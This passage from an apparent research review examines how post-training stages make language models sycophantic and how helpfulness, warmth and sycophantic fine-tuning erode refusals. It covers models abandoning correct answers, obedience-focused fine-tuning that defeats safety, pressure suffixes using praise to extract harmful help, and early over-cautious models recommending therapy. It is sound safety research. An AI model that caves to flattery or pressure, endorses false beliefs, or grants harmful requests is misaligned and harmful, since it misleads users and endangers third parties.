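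Capitulation was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, it was highest at that stage and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew with each stage.

Naming an alternative made the effect much stronger. Post-trained models switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when the user wrote "I think the answer is B" before the model had answered, and on 61% to 100% when the user wrote it afterwards. OLMo 2 gave up all its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence should give up its firm answers less readily than its less firm ones. Only the finished Qwen2.5 clearly showed this pattern, switching on about a quarter of its firmest answers.

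Base models were less consistent on this version of the test. The Mistral base model kept its firm answers, but the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time, regardless of how firm its original answer was. The finding that models rarely capitulate before post-training therefore applies to a bare objection but not to every kind of pushback.

### How to hold a conversation with a base model

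In Yang and colleagues' results, the base models yielded to 59% to 78% of rebuttals, more than any of the models trained from them. This appears to contradict Yao and colleagues' results, in which base models mostly stood by their answers.

A base model has not learned to take turns in a conversation, so researchers must choose a format for presenting one. Yang and colleagues wrote out the question, the model's answer and the user's rebuttal as a plain transcript, then ended it with the label "Revised Answer:" for the model to continue. That label implies that the answer has changed, so a model trained to predict text should often change it for that reason alone. Yao and colleagues instead gave base models the chat format used by the finished versions of the same models, and counted only replies that still gave an answer letter. This excluded the OLMo 2 base model, which stopped giving letters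 in its second reply. They also compared the plain-text and chat formats on questions that came with a suggestion, and found that the chat format neither created nor removed deference.

The two studies also used different rebuttals. All of Yang and colleagues' rebuttals named a wrong answer, which is the stronger trigger. Half of them were notes placed before the question in a fresh prompt rather than replies, so they tested the deference that Yao and colleagues found in every base model. Both groups tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and their measurements are much closer than their conclusions suggest. The model yielded to 59% of rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' study and to about half of the replies that named an alternative in Yao and colleagues' study.

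Other base-model results also need to be read with caution. One ELEPHANT test asks for a one-word verdict on whether the person describing a quarrel was at fault. SmolLM3's base model sided with the person in 0.2% of cases and OLMo 3's in 99.7%, because each gave nearly the same verdict regardless of the quarrel. On the open-ended questions, 15% to 48% of the base models' answers were coherent and responsive enough to keep. Comparisons between SFT and later stages are more reliable because the models have learned to answer questions by then.

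The problem may also explain why early studies disagreed. Yao and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues found that large pre-trained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. A year later, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's large PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist then ran part of the opinion test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The base models in Yang and colleagues' study sided with the user about 72% of the time, which fits the 2022 result. But the questions begin with a biography in which, for example, a researcher called Mark explains what he believes. A base model that sides with Mark may just be predicting what Mark would answer.

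A more recent comparison is harder to reconcile with the rest. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and finished models from five families seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers and faked earlier replies from the assistant. In four families, the base model produced less than 4% as many flips as the finished one. Llama 3.1's base model flipped 11 times and its finished model about 5,950 times. The researchers concluded that post-training largely creates the weakness, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models flipped more than finished ones when a suggestion came with the question. The comparison uses the number of flips, not the rate, so some of the gap could arise because base models answered fewer questions correctly without the cue and had fewer correct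 answers to change. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The fifth family was Qwen2.5, whose base model flipped more often than its finished version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pre-training text and write some of it. The researchers could not test whether this caused the higher flip rate, but it means that helpfulness training can influence even a base model.

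### What preference optimisation can add

The best evidence that preference optimisation contributes to sycophancy comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on 1,000 fairly easy questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and then had the user object in 17 ways. Eleven of the objections named no alternative answer, and six named a wrong one. The table gives the share of correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

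| Checkpoint | No alternative named | Wrong answer named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |

DPO more than doubled OLMo 3's capitulation rate in the first column but could not have done so in the second, because the SFT model already capitulated almost every time. This may be why Yang and colleagues, whose rebuttals always named an answer, saw an increase of only 3.3 points at the same stage.

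Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the training answers. For half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote all the preferred answers and a very small one wrote all the rejected ones. The large model backed down after 13.6% of objections that named no alternative, compared with 0.6% for the small model. DPO trains a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which here apparently included the large model's tendency to back down. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, cut the trained model's rate to 0.6%, but that model also answered far fewer questions correctly.

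The preference data contained almost no visible sycophancy. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred answer never wrongly gave way in these. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found very little sycophantic signal in this data, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. The increase in OLMo 3 therefore does not fit the usual reward argument, since the model learned to agree with users without a visible preference for agreement in the data.

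The studies agree more about particular training recipes than about training stages. All three that tested Tülu 3 found that DPO made it less likely to give way to objections, whereas all three that tested an OLMo model found that DPO made it more likely to do so, at least when the objection left room for an increase. Whether preference optimisation causes sycophancy may therefore be too general a question, since the answer depends on the data and who wrote it.

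### Where this leaves the first link

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look to pre-training and SFT before blaming human preferences for sycophancy. Blaming SFT rather than preference optimisation is still consistent with the claim that helpfulness training makes models more sycophantic, because SFT is also part of helpfulness training.

Human preferences may also enter through SFT. Language models that had already been through preference optimisation wrote much of the SFT data in these recipes. If those models had learned to comfort and agree, a new model could pick up the habit by imitation before any preference training of its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. They found that one set of human preferences from before the chatbot era activated their sycophancy direction less than the SFT data did, but regard this as a preliminary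 check.

The evidence for the first link is fairly good for emotional validation and for giving in to an objection that offers no argument, because both rise sharply after pre-training. It is weaker for accepting a user's assumptions or deferring to a claim in the prompt, because base models already do both. In mathematics, training made models less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged.

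Even where sycophancy rises, these comparisons can't show that rewarding approval caused it. SFT also teaches a model to take turns, follow instructions and act on the user's latest message. A model that changes its answer after hearing "I don't think that's right" may have learned to obey corrections rather than to please the user. The difference matters for harmful requests, which none of these studies measured. A model that has learned to obey might comply with a demand for a forged doctor's note whether or not the user complimented it first.

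## What helpfulness and warmth training do to refusal

Training a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Researchers have repeatedly found that assistants that refused almost every harmful request complied with some of them after further training on ordinary tasks, such as summarising chats or solving school maths problems.

The three main explanations for the loss of refusal are that the model forgot its safety training, learned to obey, or learned to please. Only the last would connect the loss to sycophancy. Most of these experiments use harmful requests without flattery, so they measure direct refusal and not the effect of praise.

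### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The idea that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict goes back to some of the first chat assistants. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate human judgements for each goal. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary writing and planning and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as worse.

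Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. This means they usually preferred the wrong answer, whereas a model that had learned nothing relevant would score at chance. For example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness would probably score a well-written forged doctor's note above a refusal to write one.

Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements did well on both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions of each. Assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained for both goals, which were still very helpful. This shows that harmlessness training works, but not that helpfulness training made the model refuse less often. Showing that would require a comparison with the same model before helpfulness training.

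Training can also make models too cautious. Earlier in the project, many of the models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues suspected that the training had overdone harmlessness, since a flat refusal is easier to learn than a useful answer. They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that the same conflict, which they called competing objectives, lets users talk a model out of refusing. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with the first two aims. The researchers gave GPT-4 harmless-looking instructions that left it little room to refuse, and it answered requests it would normally have declined. When they inverted the instructions in one of these prompts, GPT-4 granted none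 of the requests, so the conflict seems to have mattered more than the extra text.

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, because it comes from what the training rewards. The results for larger reward models are more encouraging, but they concern requests similar to those in the training data, not prompts designed to create a conflict. Both studies used models now several generations old. The studies explain how helpfulness could work against refusal, but neither measured how much refusal a model loses when it gets more helpfulness training.

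### What ordinary training data do

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this loss. They trained two finished assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, for one pass through a public dataset. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

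| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers also used in the tests. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage, but more passes through the data did not always do so.

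The content of the data matters as well as the amount. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of only 100 harmless examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The original model fully complied with none of the requests. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

| 100 training examples | Harmful compliance afterwards |
| --- | --- |
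| Random selection from Alpaca | 13.0% |
| Alpaca requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Random selection, with answers reformatted as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca maths questions | 56.3% |
| GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | 41.0% |

Training on the 100 Alpaca maths questions weakened refusal more than one pass through the whole of Alpaca, after which the model complied with 34.6% of the requests. List formatting raised compliance from 13.0% to 55.5%, which is even more surprising because it left the substance of the answers largely the same. The runs varied a lot, especially for GSM8K, where the standard deviation was 17.5 points, but that variation alone can't explain the gap between random examples and maths or lists.

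### Safety a few tokens deep

How refusals begin may explain why formatting matters so much. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, and the model's predictions for the rest of a harmful answer were much closer to the base model's.

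In one test, the researchers made base models start their answers with a short refusal phrase. The share of requests that the Llama-2 base model answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A base model has already learned that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get good results by changing little more than the opening of the model's answers.

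The same shortcut makes refusal fragile. If further training makes the assistant more likely to start the tenant's doctor's note with a date and an address, little may stop it from finishing the note. He et al. suggest that training on maths and list examples could have this effect by changing the model's first words from an apology to something like "1."

Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on three ordinary tasks, either in the standard way or with a penalty that discouraged changes to the first five tokens of an answer. Before this fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT to 1.8%.

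| Training task | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, opening protected | Gemma, standard | Gemma, opening protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Protecting the opening prevented most of Llama-2's loss of refusal. It barely affected how well the models learned the tasks, except that Llama-2 scored 37.4% in maths with protection and 41.7% without it. Gemma lost almost no refusal even without protection, so harmless training doesn't always weaken refusal.

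Shallow safety training explains how a small change can undo refusal, but not why the change happens. A model would be less likely to begin with "I cannot" whether it had learned to obey, to please or to number its answers.

Developers may also be able to make refusal extend further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of DPO on three models. It reports 2.7 times as much suppression as with standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer.

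### How well the finding has held up

More recent studies still find that training on harmless data weakens refusal, but they disagree about how much. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary data weakened refusal only modestly in three small Llama and Qwen models, but that the effect was much greater when training rewarded answers to harmless requests that the models tended to refuse.

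Results can differ widely even for the same model and dataset. After training on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 3.3% of harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' 2024 study and 41.0% in He and colleagues' study. The two groups used different harmful requests and AI judges, and He and colleagues trained on only 100 of the dataset's roughly 8,500 problems. It isn't clear which difference matters most.

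*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes this as a general problem. Researchers usually run each experiment once with one group of settings, and different AI judges can disagree about the same answer. Studies also conflict on whether more passes through the data make a model more or less harmful. The direction of the effect is fairly well established for small open models and some older commercial ones, but no single percentage is a good estimate of its size. How far it applies to the much stronger assistants of late 2026 is uncertain.

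### Training a model to be warm

Training on maths problems and database queries makes a model more useful, but it doesn't teach the model to seek a user's approval. Warmth training comes closer to doing so. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested warmth training on five models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

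The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o make the answers warmer, with more empathy, reassurance and informal language, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained each model on the rewritten conversations with SFT.

The warm models made more mistakes on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', a relative increase of about 60%. The article's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points. The warm models also became more sycophantic. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

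To check whether any retraining would have increased errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be concise and neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the test. So the warm style, or something that came with it, probably caused the additional errors.

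On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals. Warmth training had made them more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs, but not noticeably more likely to grant a plainly worded harmful request. This is good evidence against a general link between sycophancy and harmful compliance.

The training data may have contributed to this result, though. Ibrahim and colleagues kept refusals in the data, partly to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. They sorted the conversations into six types, including refusals, and sampled equally from each. They identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "Unfortunately", according to a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). That search would also catch a model apologising for something it was unable to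 do, so the number of real safety refusals in the data is unclear. But the models saw examples of warm refusals, which most of the harmless datasets in the earlier experiments lacked.

The researchers also added short personal statements to the factual questions. When the statements expressed admiration for the model or deference to it, the gap in errors between the warm and original models narrowed from 7.4 to 5.2 points. Statements expressing sadness widened it to 11.9 points. The interaction effect of admiration and deference on errors was therefore about minus 2 points, the opposite of what one would expect if warmth training made models especially vulnerable to flattery. This result may not carry over to harmful requests, because the statements were added only to factual questions. Training on deliberately flattering answers could also have a different effect, since warm answers don't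 have to be flattering.

### Forgetting, obeying or pleasing

The three explanations predict different results. If a model forgets its safety training, any further training without refusals should weaken refusal, whatever its tone. If it learns to obey, data that reward doing as the user says should weaken refusal most, especially where the model would otherwise decline. If it learns to please, warm and approving data should weaken refusal more than neutral data.

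The idea that models refuse less because they learn to please has the weakest evidence. Training on maths questions weakened refusal more than training on a random selection of everyday requests, even though maths gives a model little opportunity to seek approval. Warmth training made models more sycophantic without a matching fall in refusal, and this result best distinguishes pleasing from the other explanations.

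This result doesn't rule out learning to please as part of the explanation, because the refusals in the training data could have hidden its effect. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations, one with warm answers and one with neutral answers, with no refusals in either set. If the warm copy refused less often, learning to please would be part of the explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues trained both warm and cold models, but in their article they compare refusal rates only between the warm models and the originals.

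Forgetting fits the damage from neutral data better. Qi and colleagues suggested both forgetting and the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as explanations in 2023. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a related proposal, elasticity, in which a model quickly slips back towards its earlier behaviour because pre-training used far more data than safety training.

But the amount of training without refusals can't be the whole explanation, because training on maths questions led to about four times as much harmful compliance as training on the same number of random ones. "Forgetting" may also be a misleading word if the model still has what it needs to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns a harmful request into a refusal, which would explain why models can both lose and recover their safety.

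A 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues gives more direct evidence that models can learn to obey. They trained models on ten examples that contained no harmful content but taught the model to put obedience first. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In He and colleagues' study of the same Llama model, training on a hundred random Alpaca examples raised compliance to only 13.0%. The comparison is rough, partly because the obedience test used the same framing as its training examples and the Alpaca test did not. But the original models refused harmful requests under that framing, so the training must have changed how they responded to it.

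The *Safety Offset Learning* result also fits this explanation, since training did the most damage when it rewarded answering instead of refusing. The answers were harmless and didn't need to be warm or flattering to have this effect. Most likely, further training disturbs a shallow habit of opening with a refusal, and data that strongly reward answering disturb it most.

### Why production training may be different

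Developers of commercial assistants can reply that these experiments leave out the refusal training that normally accompanies helpfulness training. Bai and colleagues used their mixed data to train for both. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers started with models trained only for helpfulness and tried to make them harmless as well.

This is a good reply to the claim that helpfulness training always weakens refusal. The warmth experiment also supports this reply, since its training data included refusals and direct refusal held up. But the mix of training examples has to be right, and adding refusals to a later round of training may not fully undo the damage. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful compliance from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the rate after training was 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%,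 still about four times the original rate. They thought this was unsurprising, because the original model had learned safety through RLHF and the added examples used only SFT.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also derives theoretical limits on how well fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding a skill, even with methods designed to protect safety. The limits depend partly on how similar the datasets are.

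The reply is therefore strongest for assistants that a developer trains and releases itself, and weaker for models that other companies later customise. A letting agency might fine-tune an assistant on thousands of its old letters to tenants, none of which contains a refusal to forge a doctor's note. The agency would then need to test refusal again, because the developer's safety results would no longer apply to its model.

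## Training models on flattering answers and testing refusal

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often their warm models refused plainly worded harmful requests, but not what happened when a user pressed for an answer. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* They trained models on deliberately sycophantic answers and tested them before and after training on the same harmful requests, with and without user pressure. Their results therefore include all four rates needed to calculate an interaction effect.

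### The experiment

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, called 2B, 9B and 35B-A3B after their sizes in billions of parameters. They trained each one on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions that weakened refusal in earlier studies. None of the examples were meant to teach refusal.

The sycophancy test had 400 prompts in which agreeing with the user conflicts with good judgement, for example because the user proposes a bad plan or assumes something false. Another language model judged whether each answer flattered or validated the user excessively, not counting ordinary courtesy. After fine-tuning, 35B-A3B gave sycophantic answers to 345 of the 400 prompts, or 86%.

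The refusal test used 296 clearly harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. An answer counted as a refusal only if it gave no usable help and either declined or steered the user towards something safe. Repetitive and unclear answers counted as neither refusal nor harmful compliance, so refusals can fall without an equal rise in compliance.

For the pressure condition, the researchers added one of four short suffixes to each request. Each suffix expressed praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and demanded a direct answer. Each request had the same suffix for every model. With the praise suffix, the tenant who wants a forged doctor's note would tell the assistant how supportive it is and then insist on getting the note.

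### How much refusal the models lost

The last column below is pressure refusal minus direct refusal in percentage points, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Version | Direct refusal | Pressure refusal | Effect of pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | Base | 41.9% | 65.2% | +23.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 41.9% | 57.4% | +15.5 |
| 9B | Base | 87.2% | 90.9% | +3.7 |
| | Fine-tuned | 78.4% | 65.5% | −12.8 |
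| 35B-A3B | Base | 88.9% | 91.9% | +3.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | 80.4% | 64.2% | −16.2 |

Fine-tuning reduced pressure refusal by 7.8 points in 2B, 25.3 in 9B and 27.7 in 35B-A3B. Direct refusal also fell, by 8.8 points in 9B and 8.4 in 35B-A3B, so some of the loss was unrelated to pressure. Subtracting the fall in direct refusal gives an interaction effect of 7.8 points in 2B, 16.6 in 9B and 19.3 in 35B-A3B. The calculation is the same as in the first section, except that it uses lost refusals rather than added compliance.

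Treating the four rates for each model as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points for 2B and 9 points for each of the larger models. The effect in 2B could therefore be chance, but the other two effects are too large for the choice of requests alone to explain. These margins don't include variation between training runs, and Wang and colleagues trained with only one random seed. Five runs by He and colleagues on the same kind of data gave quite different results from one another, so a second run of Wang and colleagues' training could also give a different result.

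The effect has the same direction when measured in odds. Before fine-tuning, pressure multiplied the odds that 9B would fail to refuse by about 0.7, and afterwards by 1.9. For 35B-A3B, the multiplier rose from 0.7 to 2.3.

Pressure made all three base models refuse more often. This may be because a demand for a direct answer suggests that an assistant would normally refuse the request, so a model trained to predict text continues with a refusal. Only after fine-tuning did pressure make the larger models refuse less often. The fine-tuned 2B model still refused more often under pressure.

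Like Qwen2.5, these base models may have picked up assistant behaviour in pre-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three older base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, whereas 9B refused 87% in Wang and colleagues' test. Qwen describes the 9B base model as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" on the same page. The "untrained" side of the comparison may therefore include some helpfulness training, which could make the measured interaction effect smaller than with a model that had none.

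### Supplying a trait so that the model learns less of it

Fine-tuning could have weakened refusal for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a method they call compensatory feature injection to vary how much sycophancy the models learned from the same training data.

The method works on a model's internal activity, the list of numbers that represents the text at each token. In 2B, the list has 2,048 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few active features, chosen here from 32,768. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of changes to the list. The researchers used autoencoders that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) had already trained on the same base models.

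To find a feature linked to sycophancy, Wang and colleagues had each model write two answers to each of 1,400 requests, one sycophantic and one independent. They picked the feature whose activity differed most, on average, between the two. To check that it affected behaviour, they added its direction while 2B was writing, which turned 128 of 146 independent answers into sycophantic ones. Subtracting it turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers into independent ones.

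Next, they fine-tuned the models with the direction added wherever a model was predicting part of a training answer, then removed the direction before testing. The direction makes a model more sycophantic while it is present, but a model trained with it is less sycophantic after it is removed.

This happens because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, more when its predictions are further off. Suppose a training answer calls the user's plan brilliant, and the model gives that wording a probability of 20%. Training pushes the model towards flattery in proportion to the shortfall from 100%, which is 80 percentage points. If the added direction multiplies the odds of flattery by 7.4, the probability is already 65%, and the shortfall is only 35 points.

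Suppose training stops when the model flatters 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights must produce those odds alone. If the direction supplies a factor of 7.4, the weights only need to reach odds of about 1.2 to 1. Once the direction is removed, the model flatters 55% of the time instead of 90%.

Wang and colleagues also derive a formula from a simplified model of training:

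change in what the weights learn = −β × w / (w + ρ)

Here β is the amount injected, w is how strongly the training answers pull the model towards flattery, and ρ is how strongly the model resists changing. If w is three times ρ, each unit injected leaves the weights with three-quarters of a unit less of the trait. A negative β works against the training answers, so the weights change more to compensate and the model ends up more sycophantic. The formula is an approximation, but modest injections did shift sycophancy in the predicted directions.

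The technique adapts preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A simpler version uses a written instruction instead of changing the model's internal activity. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish and added an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They offer a similar explanation, that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

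Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Gemma model on maths exchanges in which it praised users and confirmed their correct answers. The model then began to confirm wrong answers too. Most training instructions that presented the user as correct made this less common. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise after training, but mostly left agreement with wrong answers as high as before or higher. This fits the earlier finding that praise and agreement can change separately inside a model. Suppressing one form of sycophancy may therefore not reduce harmful compliance.

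The effect on refusal is also hard to predict. When Wichers and colleagues used the same technique to stop models from learning to cheat on coding problems, compliance with harmful requests fell slightly in two models and rose in a third.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared preventative steering with other methods in nine set-ups, one of which involved sycophancy in a base model. On average, preventative steering did fairly well at keeping out an unwanted trait while letting the model learn a wanted one, though results varied a lot between set-ups. They also cite evidence that inoculation prompting makes a trait depend on context rather than removing it, so related prompts can bring it back. If preventative steering had the same weakness, a model could do well on an ordinary sycophancy test and still comply with a harmful request when a user flattered it.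 A test of refusal under pressure could reveal this.

### Less sycophancy without more direct refusal

With an injection strength of 5, sycophancy was 43.0 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning in the 2B model and 53.5 points lower in 35B-A3B. Direct refusal changed much less, falling by 7.1 points in 2B and rising by 1.7 points, or five requests, in 35B-A3B. In 9B, where Wang and colleagues used a strength of 40, sycophancy fell substantially and direct refusal fell slightly.

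Making the models more sycophantic didn't have a consistent effect either. With negative injection, direct refusal stayed the same in 9B, rose slightly in 35B-A3B and fell modestly in 2B.

The small gain in 35B-A3B is less striking than it looks, because the model had lost only 25 direct refusals in ordinary fine-tuning and so had few to regain. But this can't explain the result for 2B, which had no net loss of direct refusals in fine-tuning and then lost 21 when injection made it less sycophantic.

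As a control, Wang and colleagues injected three randomly chosen features from the same autoencoders. At strengths of 1 to 5, the sycophancy feature changed sycophancy more predictably than any of these, though its effect in 9B was small. For direct refusal, however, the random features sometimes did as well or better. *Steering Externalities* (2026) similarly reports that changes to internal activity meant only to improve ordinary helpfulness or formatting can weaken refusal. A rise in refusal after an injection therefore does not by itself show that reduced sycophancy caused it.

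### What came back under pressure

The results under pressure were quite different. For this test, Wang and colleagues chose models trained with stronger injections. Numbers in brackets are percentage-point changes from ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Injection strength | Direct refusal | Pressure refusal | Effect of pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 10 | 75.7% (+33.8) | 75.0% (+17.6) | −0.7 |
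| 9B | 80 | 76.7% (−1.7) | 80.1% (+14.5) | +3.4 |
| 35B-A3B | 30 | 85.8% (+5.4) | 90.5% (+26.4) | +4.7 |

Injection restored about 95% of the refusal under pressure that ordinary fine-tuning had removed in 35B-A3B, and 57% in 9B. The last column is more informative. Pressure slightly raised refusal in both base models but sharply lowered it after ordinary fine-tuning. With injection, pressure again raised refusal by about as much as in the base models. The 9B model still refused less often than its base version, but almost all of the remaining loss occurred whether or not requests included pressure.

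This is the study's best evidence that learning to flatter made the larger models easier to pressure. The training examples were the same with and without injection, so the difference cannot come from the examples alone.

The 2B result needs a different explanation. The model's direct refusal rose by 33.8 points, twice as much as its pressure refusal. Pressure had raised refusal by 15.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning but made almost no difference after injection. The model had become more cautious in general rather than more resistant to pressure. Direct refusal fell at an injection strength of 5 but rose sharply at 10, which suggests that injection strength has effects that the sycophancy score doesn't capture. Because all 296 requests were harmful, the test can't show whether this model also started refusing harmless ones.

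Wang and colleagues also checked whether the gains under pressure came from less harmful compliance or only from fewer unclear answers. They looked only at requests that both the ordinary and the injected model refused when asked plainly. Among 235 such requests for 35B-A3B, the ordinary model gave harmful help under pressure with 54 that the injected model did not help with, and the reverse never happened. The split was 29 to 2 among 221 requests for 9B, and 16 to 1 among 119 for 2B. So under pressure the ordinary models gave harmful answers that they had withheld without it, and the injected models did this much less often.

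It is less certain that the sycophancy feature itself was responsible. Its advantage over random features was clearest at strengths of 1 to 5, but the pressure test used 10 to 80. In 35B-A3B, random features could reduce sycophancy just as much at the higher strengths. The pressure test included no models trained with random features, so any sufficiently strong disturbance during training might have had the same benefit.

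The choice of models is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried between 13 and 18 positive strengths for each model, and they describe the revised recipes in the pressure test as exploratory. The chosen settings may therefore look better than a setting fixed in advance. For 35B-A3B, a strength of 30 was also outside the range in which the researchers had seen no obvious decline in answer quality, although only 2% of its answers on the sycophancy test were repetitive or unclear.

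The pressure test also included models with negative injection, which refused about as often as the ordinarily fine-tuned models. But the researchers had picked the negative 2B and 9B models because their sycophancy was within 2 points of ordinary fine-tuning, so the similar refusal rates are weak evidence of whether more sycophantic models would have refused less.

### What else the models may have learned

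Some of the sycophantic training answers may have complied with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues used seven kinds of prompt to find the sycophancy feature. One kind was harmful requests, for which the sycophantic answer was to comply. Harmful requests also made up 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test. The paper does not state whether the 1,000 training answers covered the same seven kinds. If they were split equally among the seven, about 140 would have been answers to harmful requests.

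That would change the meaning of the result, because the models could have learned harmful compliance directly instead of carrying over a habit of pleasing people. Refusal of direct requests fell only modestly, which is some evidence against this, since extensive training on harmful compliance should have lowered it more. But the evidence isn't decisive, because an answer can approve of a harmful plan without giving usable help with it. The sycophancy feature has the same problem, because the researchers selected it partly from pairs in which only one answer complied with a harmful request. Injecting it may have changed how much harmful compliance the models learned as well as how much flattery.

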